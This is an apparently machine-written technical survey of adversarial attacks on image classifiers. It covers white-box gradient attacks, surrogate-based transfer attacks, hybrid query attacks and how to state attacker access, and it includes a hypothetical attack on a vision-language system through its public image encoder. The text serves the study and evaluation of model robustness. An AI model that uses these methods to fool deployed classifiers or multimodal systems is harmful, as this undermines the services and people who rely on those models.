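# White-box gradient attacks and black-box transfer attacks: objectives, surrogate models and attacker access

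## Adversarial examples, loss gradients and the discovery of transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. A white-box attack computes the alteration using the gradients of the target model, the model the attacker wants to fool. A transfer attack uses the gradients of surrogate models, whose weights the attacker has, and then submits the resulting image to a target the attacker has never queried. Both attacks rely on a few definitions, mostly from ordinary classifier training.

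### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image x and returns one number for each of K classes. These numbers are the logits. They can have any size and either sign, and the class with the largest logit is the model's prediction. The softmax function turns logits z₁ to z_K into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one:

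$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the model is, usually the cross-entropy loss. For a single labelled image, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

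Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe training as a search over the weights to lower the loss, and an attack as a search over the input to raise it while the weights stay fixed. The attacker therefore wants the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, this input gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter and everything else stayed the same. Backpropagation, which also computes the weight gradients in training, computes the whole input gradient in one backward pass. That pass runs through every layer of the network and needs the weights, so an attacker who sees only the model's outputs cannot run it.

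For the log-probability of the correct class y, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_y = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left( \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k \right)$$

Moving the image against this gradient lowers the correct class's logit relative to the other logits, each weighted by its class's current probability. The most probable wrong classes therefore affect the gradient much more than the hundreds of classes to which the model assigns almost no probability.

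### Two goals and one sign convention

In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a class t in advance and succeeds only if the model predicts t. The attacker's loss ℓ is the quantity the attacker minimises:

- untargeted: ℓ = log p_y, the log-probability of the true class
- targeted: ℓ = −log p_t, minus the log-probability of the chosen class

In the three-class example, where the first class is correct, the untargeted ℓ starts at −0.41 and falls without limit as the model's probability for that class approaches zero. For a targeted attack towards the third class, ℓ starts at 2.41 and cannot fall below zero.

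Papers use different signs for the attack objective. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) minimise the log-probability of the true class, as here, in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. Mądry and colleagues maximise the training loss, which is the same untargeted attack with the sign flipped. The targeted ℓ is the cross-entropy loss with the attacker's label in place of the true one.

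### The L-infinity norm

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could swap in a different picture. The most common limit is on the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, meaning the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. Take an image of three grey pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | L-infinity norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | – |
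| Altered image A | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Altered image B | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Altered image C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Under an L-infinity budget ε of 8/255, or about 0.031, images A and B are allowed and C is not, although C leaves two pixels unchanged. (The denominator is 255 because 8-bit images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255.) B changes more of the picture than A without using more of the budget. The norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so an attacker has good reason to change every pixel by the full ε.

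The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The most damaging change moves each value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If there are n pixel values and the weights have average size m, the output moves by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. At ε = 8/255, weights with an average size of 0.001 are enough to move the output by 4.7, which would easily reverse the logits in the example above.

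### How researchers found transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that imperceptible changes to images could mislead image networks, and that changes found using one network often worked on others. Their search was targeted, meaning that it looked for the image nearest to the original that the network would assign to a chosen wrong label. They measured distance with the L2 norm (ordinary Euclidean distance), not L-infinity.

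Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such a finely tuned change was an accident of a single training run. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, into two separate halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half, and a third network, with the same shape as the first, on the other half. Images that always fooled the first network fooled the second 26.2% of the time and the third only 5.9%. The last figure is low, since these networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits. But the search had stopped at the smallest change that worked, so the images lay barely across the first network's decision boundary. When the same changes were enlarged from a typical size of 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size caused errors in under 3% of cases.

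Even in the earliest results, the transfer rate also depended on which model the images were made for and which they were tested on. Unenlarged images made for the second network fooled the first 6.25% of the time, about a quarter of the rate in the other direction.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets of the input space, scattered as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. This doesn't readily explain transfer, since there is no obvious reason for two networks to have pockets in the same places. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed instead that adversarial examples lie along particular directions. They argued that modern networks behave almost linearly, because linear behaviour makes them easy to train, and that the εmn effect therefore applies to them too. When they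 shifted an image of a digit by increasing amounts along the sign of its input gradient, the network misclassified it over long, continuous ranges.

On this view, a change that fools one model will also harm another if it is large enough and has a positive dot product with the second model's loss gradient. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so this condition should often hold. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models erred, the linear one gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. They accepted that linearity did not explain every shared mistake. Some digits are easy for any model to confuse, so a fair amount of agreement is expected, and the gap between the two figures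 is better evidence for the linear explanation than either figure alone.

Until then, researchers had mostly observed transfer between networks on their own machines. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016, published 2017) used transfer to attack a remote classifier. They had MetaMind, an online service, train a digit classifier whose weights and architecture they could not see. They then trained a local substitute on the labels the remote model returned, adding synthetic images where the substitute's output was changing fastest. With ε = 0.3, the remote model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial digits made using the substitute.

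That budget is nearly ten times 8/255. Digit images are close to pure black and white and stay legible under it, but the percentage is little evidence of how the attack would perform on photographs. The substitute had 81.2% accuracy on test digits, against about 95% for the remote model, so a surrogate can evidently work well without being as accurate as the target. In present terms, the attack is a hybrid of transfer and query-based attacks. It optimised each adversarial image on the substitute alone, as a transfer attack does, but it had already sent the target thousands of queries to build that substitute.

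Later in 2016, three of the same researchers studied how far transfer extends beyond neural networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found that a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests and has no gradient, misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial digits made using a logistic regression model. Their neural network was the most resistant, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the kind of model used to make the images.

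### Why targeted examples were harder

These earlier experiments used small images with few classes, and the successful attacks were mostly untargeted. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested both untargeted and targeted attacks on five well-known networks using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 100 images that all five networks classified correctly.

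Untargeted examples generated from a single network transferred well, with other networks classifying only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Targeted examples always worked on the network used to generate them, but other networks predicted the chosen class for only 0% to 4% of them. When Liu and colleagues optimised each image against four networks jointly and tested it on the fifth, that network predicted the chosen class 11% to 46% of the time.

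When Liu and colleagues used a single network to make changes about as large as the joint attack's, the rate stayed between 0% and 5%, so the joint attack's higher rate came from the extra networks rather than the larger changes. It is less clear how much of the improvement reflects general weaknesses, because three of the five networks were ResNets, versions of one design with different depths. The best results, 38% to 46%, came when the held-out network was a ResNet and the other two ResNets were among the four used in the attack. For GoogLeNet, which had no other version of its design in the set, the rate was 11%. The changes were also large by current standards. Their measured root mean square was about 30 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the largest change to a pixel can never be smaller than the root mean square, so a typical image would have had changes nearly four times as large as an 8/255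 budget allows.

They explain the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks geometrically. Around a given photograph, the region where a network still predicts the true class had much the same shape for all five networks. An image outside that region for one network is therefore probably outside it for the others, which is enough for an untargeted attack. A targeted attack must also reach the region of a particular class, and further from the original image the class regions differed between networks, even among the ResNets. In a plot for an adversarial image made using four of the networks, the fifth had a region for the target class in roughly the same place, but it was much smaller.

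Liu and colleagues also found that the input gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, and took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account. That conclusion seems too strong. The linear account requires only that the gradients overlap positively, and with 150,000 or so pixel values, two gradients can be nearly perpendicular and still overlap far more than two random directions would. The finding does suggest that one network's gradient is a poor guide to another's. For the digit classifiers, Papernot, Jha and colleagues had found the signs of the substitute's and target's gradients strongly correlated, though they had trained the substitute to imitate the target.

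*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, still described the reasons for transfer as unknown. It noted a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that the cause lies in the data, because models of every design learn the same predictive but fragile features. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

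A white-box attacker follows the gradient of the target model's own loss, which directly measures progress towards fooling it, but the optimisation problem is still hard. A transfer attacker uses gradients from surrogate models instead and hopes that the resulting image also fools the target. Even if the image fools every surrogate, the target may still classify it correctly. Gong's *Adversarial examples (black-box)* lists the lack of a theoretical guarantee of transfer as the method's main weakness.

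## Stating what the attacker can see

An attack's success rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the target, and two papers that both call their attack "black-box" may assume very different levels of access. An evaluation therefore needs to list separately the attacker's access to the target itself, to its outputs, and to other models and data.

### White-box access

A complete statement of white-box access covers the target's architecture, weights and preprocessing, which is the resizing, cropping and rescaling of pixel values done before an image reaches the network. An attacker who gets the preprocessing wrong differentiates a slightly different function and may also apply the budget ε to the wrong version of the image.

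If the target has a defence, the attacker should know about that too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes this knowledge in white-box access. Some defences work only by disrupting the gradients, and researchers have beaten several of them by replacing the step that disrupts them with a smooth approximation during the backward pass. One group got round 13 published defences with attacks designed specifically for them. Surviving a white-box attack is weak evidence of robustness if the attacker did not know about the defence.

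An attacker can have a model on their own machine without having white-box access to it. For example, the model may run inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights. The attacker can then send it as many images as they like but cannot compute its gradients.

### Four dimensions of black-box access

The enclave example comes from Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, who surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers. Earlier surveys had grouped attacks by method. Suya and colleagues sorted them by what the attacker has, using four dimensions:

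| Dimension | Levels, from least to most access |
|---|---|
| Interactive queries | none; some |
| Detail of the target's answer | label only; scores for the k most probable classes (top-k); scores for every class |
| Quality of the attacker's data | no overlap with the target's training distribution; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | too little to train a useful surrogate; enough |

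A query counts as interactive if the attacker can learn from the answer before submitting the final image. A transfer attacker sends the target only the finished image. The number of queries also matters, because providers charge for them and limit their rate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues add in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022) that query attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which a provider can spot in its logs.

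The detail of the answer determines how the attacker can measure progress. With scores for every class, the attacker can calculate the loss ℓ on the target for any image, then estimate its gradient from small differences or keep random changes that lower it. When the attacker sees only labels, most small changes to the image leave the answer the same. Label-only attacks therefore tend to start from an image that already gets the wanted answer (for a targeted attack, a picture of the chosen class) and move it towards the original while keeping that answer.

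Data quality depends on how much the distribution of the attacker's data overlaps with that of the target's training data. An attacker who collects new photographs in the same way as the target's developer has complete overlap, even if the two share no pictures. The threshold for data quantity is vaguer. Suya and colleagues suggest asking whether the attacker could train a surrogate whose accuracy is within some chosen distance of the target's, but Papernot, Jha and colleagues' digit substitute worked well even though its accuracy was well below its target's.

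### What a downloaded surrogate brings with it

Most transfer attackers collect no data and download surrogates that someone else has trained. Suya and colleagues treat such pretrained models as a further sub-axis. They sensibly rate the attacker's data quantity as zero and its data quality as that of the data used to train the surrogate.

An attacker with no images of their own can download one ImageNet classifier and use it as a surrogate to attack another. The surrogate's weights encode which features of the ImageNet photographs predict which labels, and the attacker uses this information through the gradients. Saying that this attacker has "no access to the training data" would be literally true but quite misleading. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that the cause of transfer lies in the data, the attack may work mostly because both classifiers were trained on the same photographs.

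Suya and colleagues therefore put this attacker in the row for complete overlap. Most of the well-known transfer methods are there too.

### Empty cells and the top-k experiment

The four dimensions give 24 combinations, since the detail of the model's answers matters only when the attacker can query it. Suya and colleagues found no attacks for 12 of them. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of data, but it overlaps little or not at all with the target's. This gap is strange because almost anyone can collect many roughly similar pictures from the internet, while few people can sample from a company's private training data.

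The other four empty cells involve top-k scores or labels. Only one of the six top-k cells contains an attack, although commercial services usually return this kind of answer. Google's Cloud Vision has tens of thousands of possible labels, and a full list of scores would be no use to an ordinary customer. Clarifai, another provider, returns at most 200.

To see whether existing methods would carry over, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a random search designed for models that return a score for every class. In their targeted setting, the attacker wants the model to predict a chosen class, but the model returns only its top class and that class's score. The chosen class is usually not the top class, so the attacker cannot tell whether its score is rising. The adapted attack therefore starts from an image of the chosen class and gradually makes it more like the original image while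 keeping the chosen class on top.

With up to 100,000 queries per image, the adapted attack passed a 30% success rate and clearly beat the only existing top-k attack. But SignFlip, a label-only attack, did better over most of the range, even though it used strictly less information.

An attacker can always ignore the scores, so having them cannot make an attacker worse off. The result shows that nobody had yet found a good way to use them. Using them well would probably help a lot, since at 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with full scores almost always succeeded. Anyone testing a service that returns top-k scores should include label-only attacks, or they may report the weakness of the top-k methods as robustness of the service.

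### How NIST draws the lines

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) treats query access as a capability, separate from the attacker's knowledge, which it divides into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The taxonomy's examples include one who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who knows the feature representation (the numerical form in which the model receives its inputs) and has data distributed identically to the training data.

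These labels are coarser than Suya and colleagues' dimensions. "Black-box" covers both an attacker who can send thousands of queries and one who can send none. Vassilev and colleagues divide query-based attacks into score-based and decision-based (label-only) ones, but have no separate category for top-k access.

The boundary of white-box access is also a little unclear. Under the general definition, an attacker who has the weights but not the training data is gray-box, but the definition in the chapter on white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters. The narrower requirement is more useful for gradient attacks, because computing an input gradient doesn't require the training data.

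If having identically distributed data makes an attacker gray-box, then having a surrogate trained on such data arguably does too. Most published "black-box" transfer results on ImageNet would then be gray-box results.

### What "no access" usually leaves in place

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) uses a typical threat model, which rules out queries and any access to the target's weights. The threat model does not mention data, but the surrogates and targets are ImageNet classifiers and the test images come from ImageNet's validation set. Zhao and colleagues state explicitly that their surrogates and targets share a public training set and differ only in architecture, and they call this the most common transfer setting.

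An evaluation with no queries and no target weights will usually still assume most of the following:

- The attacker knows the target's task, for example that it sorts photographs by their main object.
- The surrogate and target have the same classes, or at least many classes in common.
- Their training data is similar, and often identical.
- The attacker knows the input size and can deliver the image unaltered. Zhao and colleagues prepared images at 299 by 299 pixels for one network and 224 by 224 for the other three, and applied no further preprocessing to the adversarial images. A deployed service might well resize or compress an upload.
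- Good open models exist for the task. They do for everyday photographs, but Suya and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other fields, especially security-critical ones.
- The attacker chose the step size, number of iterations and other settings without looking at results on the target.

The last item is easy to violate by accident. An attacker who tries several settings and keeps the one that most often fools the target has queried the target, even if the threat model allows no queries.

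The choice of test images can also help the attacker. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 images that all four of their networks classified correctly, so any error comes from the attack. An attacker who cannot query the target would not know which images it classifies correctly.

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested whether the success of untargeted attacks falls roughly in proportion to the overlap between the surrogate's and target's training data. They gave both models the same architecture and trained each on half of a dataset, so that they could vary the overlap without changing the amount of training data. With CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, each model learned 50 classes, and the two models shared between 2% and 100% of them. They measured success by how far the attack lowered the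 target's accuracy on the shared classes.

Less shared data could greatly reduce attack success, but success did not vary with the degree of overlap as expected, and the pattern differed between datasets. An evaluator therefore cannot estimate success against a private target by scaling down a result from the complete-overlap setting.

Richards and colleagues attributed part of the problem to perturbations that only move an image into a similar class. If the surrogate has many dog breeds, the attacker can fool it by turning one breed into another, which is useless if the target has only one class for dogs. To address this, they hid a random selection of the surrogate's classes, computed a perturbation, repeated this many times and averaged the results. With this change, an attacker could reliably estimate a lower bound on success.

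The motivating example was a hospital system that judges pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs might want to fool the system. They could build their own dataset, but they couldn't send the system queries and probably wouldn't know which categories of pain it uses.

### Targeted transfer without shared classes

A targeted attack can work even when the surrogate lacks the class that the attacker wants the target to predict. The attacker cannot maximise that class's probability on the surrogate, so Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have …*, looked for a proxy class, meaning a surrogate class that the target tends to confuse with the chosen one.

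The researchers grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as birds and big cats, and assigned 15 to the surrogate models and the other 15 to the target models. In one version of the test, the surrogates and targets had obviously related classes, such as different kinds of dog. In a harder version, all the dogs were on one side and all the cats on the other.

To find proxy classes, the researchers passed ordinary images from the surrogates' classes through a target model and recorded the labels it returned. If the target often labelled lizards as snakes, the surrogates' "lizard" class could stand in for the target's "snake" class. They then optimised each image on two surrogates jointly, with ε = 16/255, and tested it on six target architectures.

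They compared two attacks. One minimised the usual targeted loss at the surrogates' output, with the proxy as the chosen class. The other worked on the surrogates' intermediate layers, changing the image until its internal features resembled those of the proxy class. A third test used ordinary ImageNet surrogates against models that classify photographs of places into 365 categories (Places365). The table gives the average success rate for some of the pairs:

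| Test | Chosen class | Proxy class | Output-layer attack | Intermediate-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related classes | dog (terrier or retriever) | spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Related classes | large vehicle | small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Related classes | large vehicle | boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Less related classes | large vehicle | train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Less related classes | spider | insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
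| Less related classes | fungus | fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| ImageNet to Places365 | campsite | mountain tent | 2.0% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet to Places365 | hot spring | geyser | 0.1% | 6.6% |

Targeted transfer is possible without shared labels, but not for every class an attacker might want. The best pairs did at least as well as the roughly 50% that Inkawhich and colleagues cite as a high rate when all labels are shared. However, they tested only pairs that the target model often confused, and several of those still failed. Success also depended heavily on the starting image. Attacks aimed at "snake" worked 84% of the time on images of monkeys and 32% of the time on images of clothing.

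In the two tests with broader classes, both models learned from ImageNet photographs of a similar general style, although their classes did not overlap.

The search for proxies also uses queries. Inkawhich and colleagues describe the number as small, and the queries need to return only labels, but for the Places365 test they ran ImageNet's entire validation set of 50,000 images through a Places365 model. However, the confusions were much the same for every target architecture trained on the same data, so an attacker could find them on one model and use them against another. Many were also easy to guess. The attack would no longer be a pure transfer attack if the attacker queried the target for them instead of guessing.

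### A few queries change the problem

Hybrid attacks use surrogates and queries together. In some, the surrogates give a query attack a better starting image or better directions to try. In others, the queries provide labels for training the surrogates further or show which surrogates most resemble the target.

The simplest hybrid attack runs a transfer attack first, then uses queries on the images where it fails. Suya and colleagues did this with four surrogates and Square Attack. A published hybrid called ODS-RGF had averaged 1,242 queries per image against Square Attack's 2,317, but that comparison mostly measured the value of surrogates, because only ODS-RGF used them. With surrogates, Square Attack averaged 117 queries and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

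Inkawhich and colleagues found a similar benefit when the surrogate and target models shared no classes. When they tried to make the target model label images as "mustelids" (the weasel family) using "monkey" as the proxy class, their intermediate-layer attack succeeded 24% of the time with no queries during the attack, 61% with 500 and 81% with 1,000. A query attack that started from scratch succeeded 0%, 12% and 30% of the time with the same numbers of queries.

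Even a handful of queries can be enough if the attacker uses them to reweight the surrogates. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, give each of the T surrogates a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to one. Writing ℓ(f, x′) for the attacker's loss on model f, any choice of weights produces one adversarial image:

$$x^*(w) = \underset{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i \, \ell(f_i, x')$$

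The attacker then looks for the weights whose image works best on the target:

$$\min_{w} \; \ell\big(f_{\text{target}},\, x^*(w)\big)$$

The search begins with equal weights, so its first query is an ordinary transfer attack on the surrogate average. If that fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and makes two new images, one with its weight slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. The attacker sends both to the target, keeps the better weights and moves on to another surrogate. (Cai and colleagues used a loss based on the gap between logits instead of log-probabilities, and found that the two performed similarly.)

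All the gradients come from the surrogates. The attacker uses queries only to choose among images the surrogates have produced, so with 20 surrogates the search covers 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. Targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers exceeded 90% success with an average of three queries per image, or about one round of adjustment. Untargeted attacks exceeded 99% with an average of one to two queries, so many of those images must have succeeded on the first query, as pure transfer attacks. An evaluation of a hybrid attack should report the first-query success rate separately.

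*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* describes a hybrid attack that uses the surrogate's gradients as search directions. With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it fooled a VGG-16 on 99.9% of images, with a median of six queries. The method assumes that different networks learn similar functions. This is reasonable for two ImageNet classifiers, and Cai and colleagues' surrogates and main targets were ImageNet classifiers too. An attack that needs few queries still makes the hidden assumptions of the no-query setting, and its low query count may depend on them.

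### One access table for three evaluations

The same table can describe quite different evaluations. The first column below describes Zhao and colleagues' basic transfer test between ImageNet classifiers, without defences. The second describes Cai and colleagues' untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which succeeded on 91% of images.

The last column describes a hypothetical case. A developer trains a language model to answer questions using the output of a public image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The developer leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and publishes the whole system. An evaluator then optimises an image on the encoder alone and reports a transfer attack.

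| | ImageNet to ImageNet | Google Cloud Vision | Open model with a public encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's weights | withheld | withheld | public, but the attacker uses only the encoder's |
| Preprocessing | known | unknown | known |
| Defence | none | unknown | none |
| Queries | none | 2.9 per image on average, including the last | none |
| Answer available to the attacker | none | scores for the top labels | none |
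| Labels | the same 1,000 classes | tens of thousands, only partly matching the surrogates' | free text |
| Target's training data | same as the surrogates' | private | same as the surrogate's for the encoder, different for the language model |
| Attacker's own data | none for most methods | none | none |
| Surrogates | other ImageNet classifiers | ImageNet classifiers | the target's own encoder |
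| Anything fitted to the target | settings chosen partly from transfer rates among the same four networks | surrogate weights, for each image | nothing |
| NIST category | gray-box | black-box | gray-box |

In the ImageNet test, the attacker knows almost everything about the target except its exact architecture and weights. The test is useful for comparing attack methods, but its success rates are weak evidence of how well those methods would work against a private model with different labels and data.

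The attacker in the Google test uses queries to make up for what it doesn't know about the service, so the 91% doesn't estimate how well a transfer attack would do there. It is also unknown whether Google's training data overlaps with ImageNet. In Suya and colleagues' categories, the test belongs in the only top-k cell that contains an attack if there is no overlap, and in a cell they list as empty if there is some.

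The hypothetical case is the most likely to mislead, because "no queries, surrogate only" describes it accurately even though the attacker has part of the target. By the chain rule, any gradient from the language model reaches the pixels through the encoder. An attacker who has the encoder can compute the encoder's part of that gradient exactly, and has to guess only how the language model will use the encoder's output. This is closer to a white-box attack on half of the target than to transfer between separate models. If the developer had trained the encoder further, the public version would only be similar to the one in the target, so the table should also record whether this happened. Since all the weights are public, a real attacker could follow the gradient of the whole system.

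## The objective for one target, for all targets and for a set of surrogates

A white-box attacker and a transfer attacker can use the same loss ℓ and the same budget ε. The difference lies in the models on which they evaluate the loss. From here on, x_nat is the original image and x the altered one. An attacker who has the weights of the target f* solves

$$\min_x \; \ell(f^*(x)) \quad \text{subject to } \|x - x_{\text{nat}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

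An attacker who wants a single image to work on a whole class F of models would like to solve

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{f \in F}\big[\ell(f(x))\big] \quad \text{subject to } \|x - x_{\text{nat}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Nobody can compute that expectation, because F includes models the attacker has never seen. A transfer attacker with T surrogates therefore solves

$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell(f_i(x)) \quad \text{subject to } \|x - x_{\text{nat}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

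All three problems minimise an average of ℓ over a collection of models. The second minimises the population objective, which is the expectation of ℓ over F, and the third minimises the surrogate average. If F contains only f*, the expectation is ℓ(f*(x)) and the second problem becomes the first. If F contains only the surrogates, all equally likely, the second becomes the third.

The constraint involves only the two images, so all three problems have the same set of candidates. No transfer attack can therefore reach a lower loss on the target than an exact solution to the first problem. If a transfer attack reaches a lower loss on the target than the white-box attack did, the white-box optimiser did not find an exact solution.

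### Two papers, two signs

The second and third formulas appear almost unchanged in Chen and colleagues and in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A different Liu led the 2016 study of targeted transfer, so the years distinguish the two below. Both papers minimise a loss, which is a log-probability in Chen and colleagues and minus a log-probability in Liu and colleagues (2024).

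These are the untargeted and targeted cases of ℓ, since y is the true class in the first paper and the chosen class in the second. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives both cases, with the same signs as here. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a widely used iterative attack, instead maximises the cross-entropy on the true class, as Mądry and colleagues do.

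Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues (2024) both restate Dong and colleagues' update as adding the sign of the accumulated gradient to the image. This is correct for Dong and colleagues' untargeted attack, which maximises the loss. Anyone implementing the formula for a loss that the attacker wants to minimise has to subtract the step instead.

### The missing distribution

An expectation over F requires a probability distribution over models, and papers rarely state one. Chen and colleagues define F as the set of possible image classifiers for a given task. Liu and colleagues (2024) define it as the set of all image classifiers, and their convergence theorem assumes only that the surrogates are independent draws from "some distribution on F".

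Averaging over a set of networks F requires a probability for each network. Suppose F contains 90 convolutional networks and 10 vision transformers, and an image fools every convolutional network and no transformer. Its success rate is 90% if all networks are equally likely, and 50% if the two families are equally likely.

The goal that Liu and colleagues (2024) state in words is an image that every model in F assigns to the chosen class. This is impossible if "all image classifiers" is taken literally, because F then includes a classifier that ignores the image and always returns the true label, which no perturbation can fool. The average is still reasonable to minimise.

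In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explicitly put a distribution on a classifier's weights and treat the trained surrogates as draws from it. This makes sense if the target is another run of a similar training procedure, but it is less clear what it means for a target with a different architecture and training recipe.

Zheng and colleagues use two distributions, one for the surrogates and one for the possible targets. Their example is an attacker who uses a ResNet-50 against a vision transformer. Both may have learned from the same photographs, but the two are hardly draws from the same distribution. On this account, the surrogate average approximates the average over models like the surrogates. That may differ from the average over models like the target, and adding more surrogates of the same kind won't close the difference.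 (Theorems on both gaps come later.)

In practice, the choice of test models determines the distribution of targets. Liu and colleagues (2024) took 64 surrogates from two public model libraries and chose seven targets because they were well known and different from the surrogates. They accept that this does not strictly satisfy their theorem's assumption. Chen and colleagues tested on 31 models, taking one of each type from two libraries and adding seven other defences. An average over that list gives AlexNet, a network from 2012, the same weight as a recent transformer. This is a good benchmark, but few attackers would consider the two equally likely targets.

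Most attackers care about one unknown member of F. For them, the distribution is best read as their belief about which model they face. An attacker with good reason to think the target is a transformer should give transformers more weight. But these attackers want the highest probability of fooling the target, while the population objective measures the expected log-probability. The two can favour different images, as the example below shows.

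### Surrogates as training data

Replacing an expectation with an average over a sample is also how people train classifiers. Dong and colleagues drew the comparison explicitly, describing an attack as "training" an adversarial example with models as the data:

| Training a classifier | Making a transferable adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Perturbation |
| Training images | Surrogate models |
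| Average loss on the training images | Surrogate average |
| Expected loss on new images | Population objective |
| Accuracy on held-out images | Success rate on held-out models |
| Overfitting | Fooling the surrogates but not the target |

The problem in the last row occurs in practice. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a basic iterative attack on three ImageNet networks fooled those networks 99.6% of the time but a held-out ResNet-152 only 43.5% of the time. In ordinary training, a gap that size between training and test accuracy would suggest severe overfitting.

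By this analogy, methods that help classifiers generalise should also help perturbations transfer. Researchers have borrowed many of these methods, including momentum and random transformations of the image during the attack, which Chen and colleagues compare to data augmentation.

The attacker's "dataset" of surrogates is tiny. ImageNet's usual training set has more than a million images, while the attack in Liu and colleagues (2024) counts as large-scale with 64 surrogates, from which it has to determine 150,528 pixel values. The budget ε helps by limiting how far the perturbation can go to fit those surrogates. The surrogates are also far from independent, since most public classifiers learned from the same photographs and many share a design, so ten of them may provide much less information than ten independent draws.

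A deployed classifier will process many new images, so it makes sense to care about its average loss over them, whereas an adversarial image may be used against only one model.

### Averaging losses, probabilities or logits

With several surrogates, the attacker can average at three different points in the calculation. For an untargeted attack, with p_y^(i) as surrogate i's probability for the true class and z^(i) as its logits, the quantities to minimise are:

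$$\text{losses:} \quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_y^{(i)}(x)$$

$$\text{probabilities:} \quad \log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_y^{(i)}(x)\right)$$

$$\text{logits:} \quad \log \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} z^{(i)}(x)\right)$$

Only the first is the surrogate average defined above. The other two combine the surrogates into one classifier and attack that. With a single surrogate, all three are the same.

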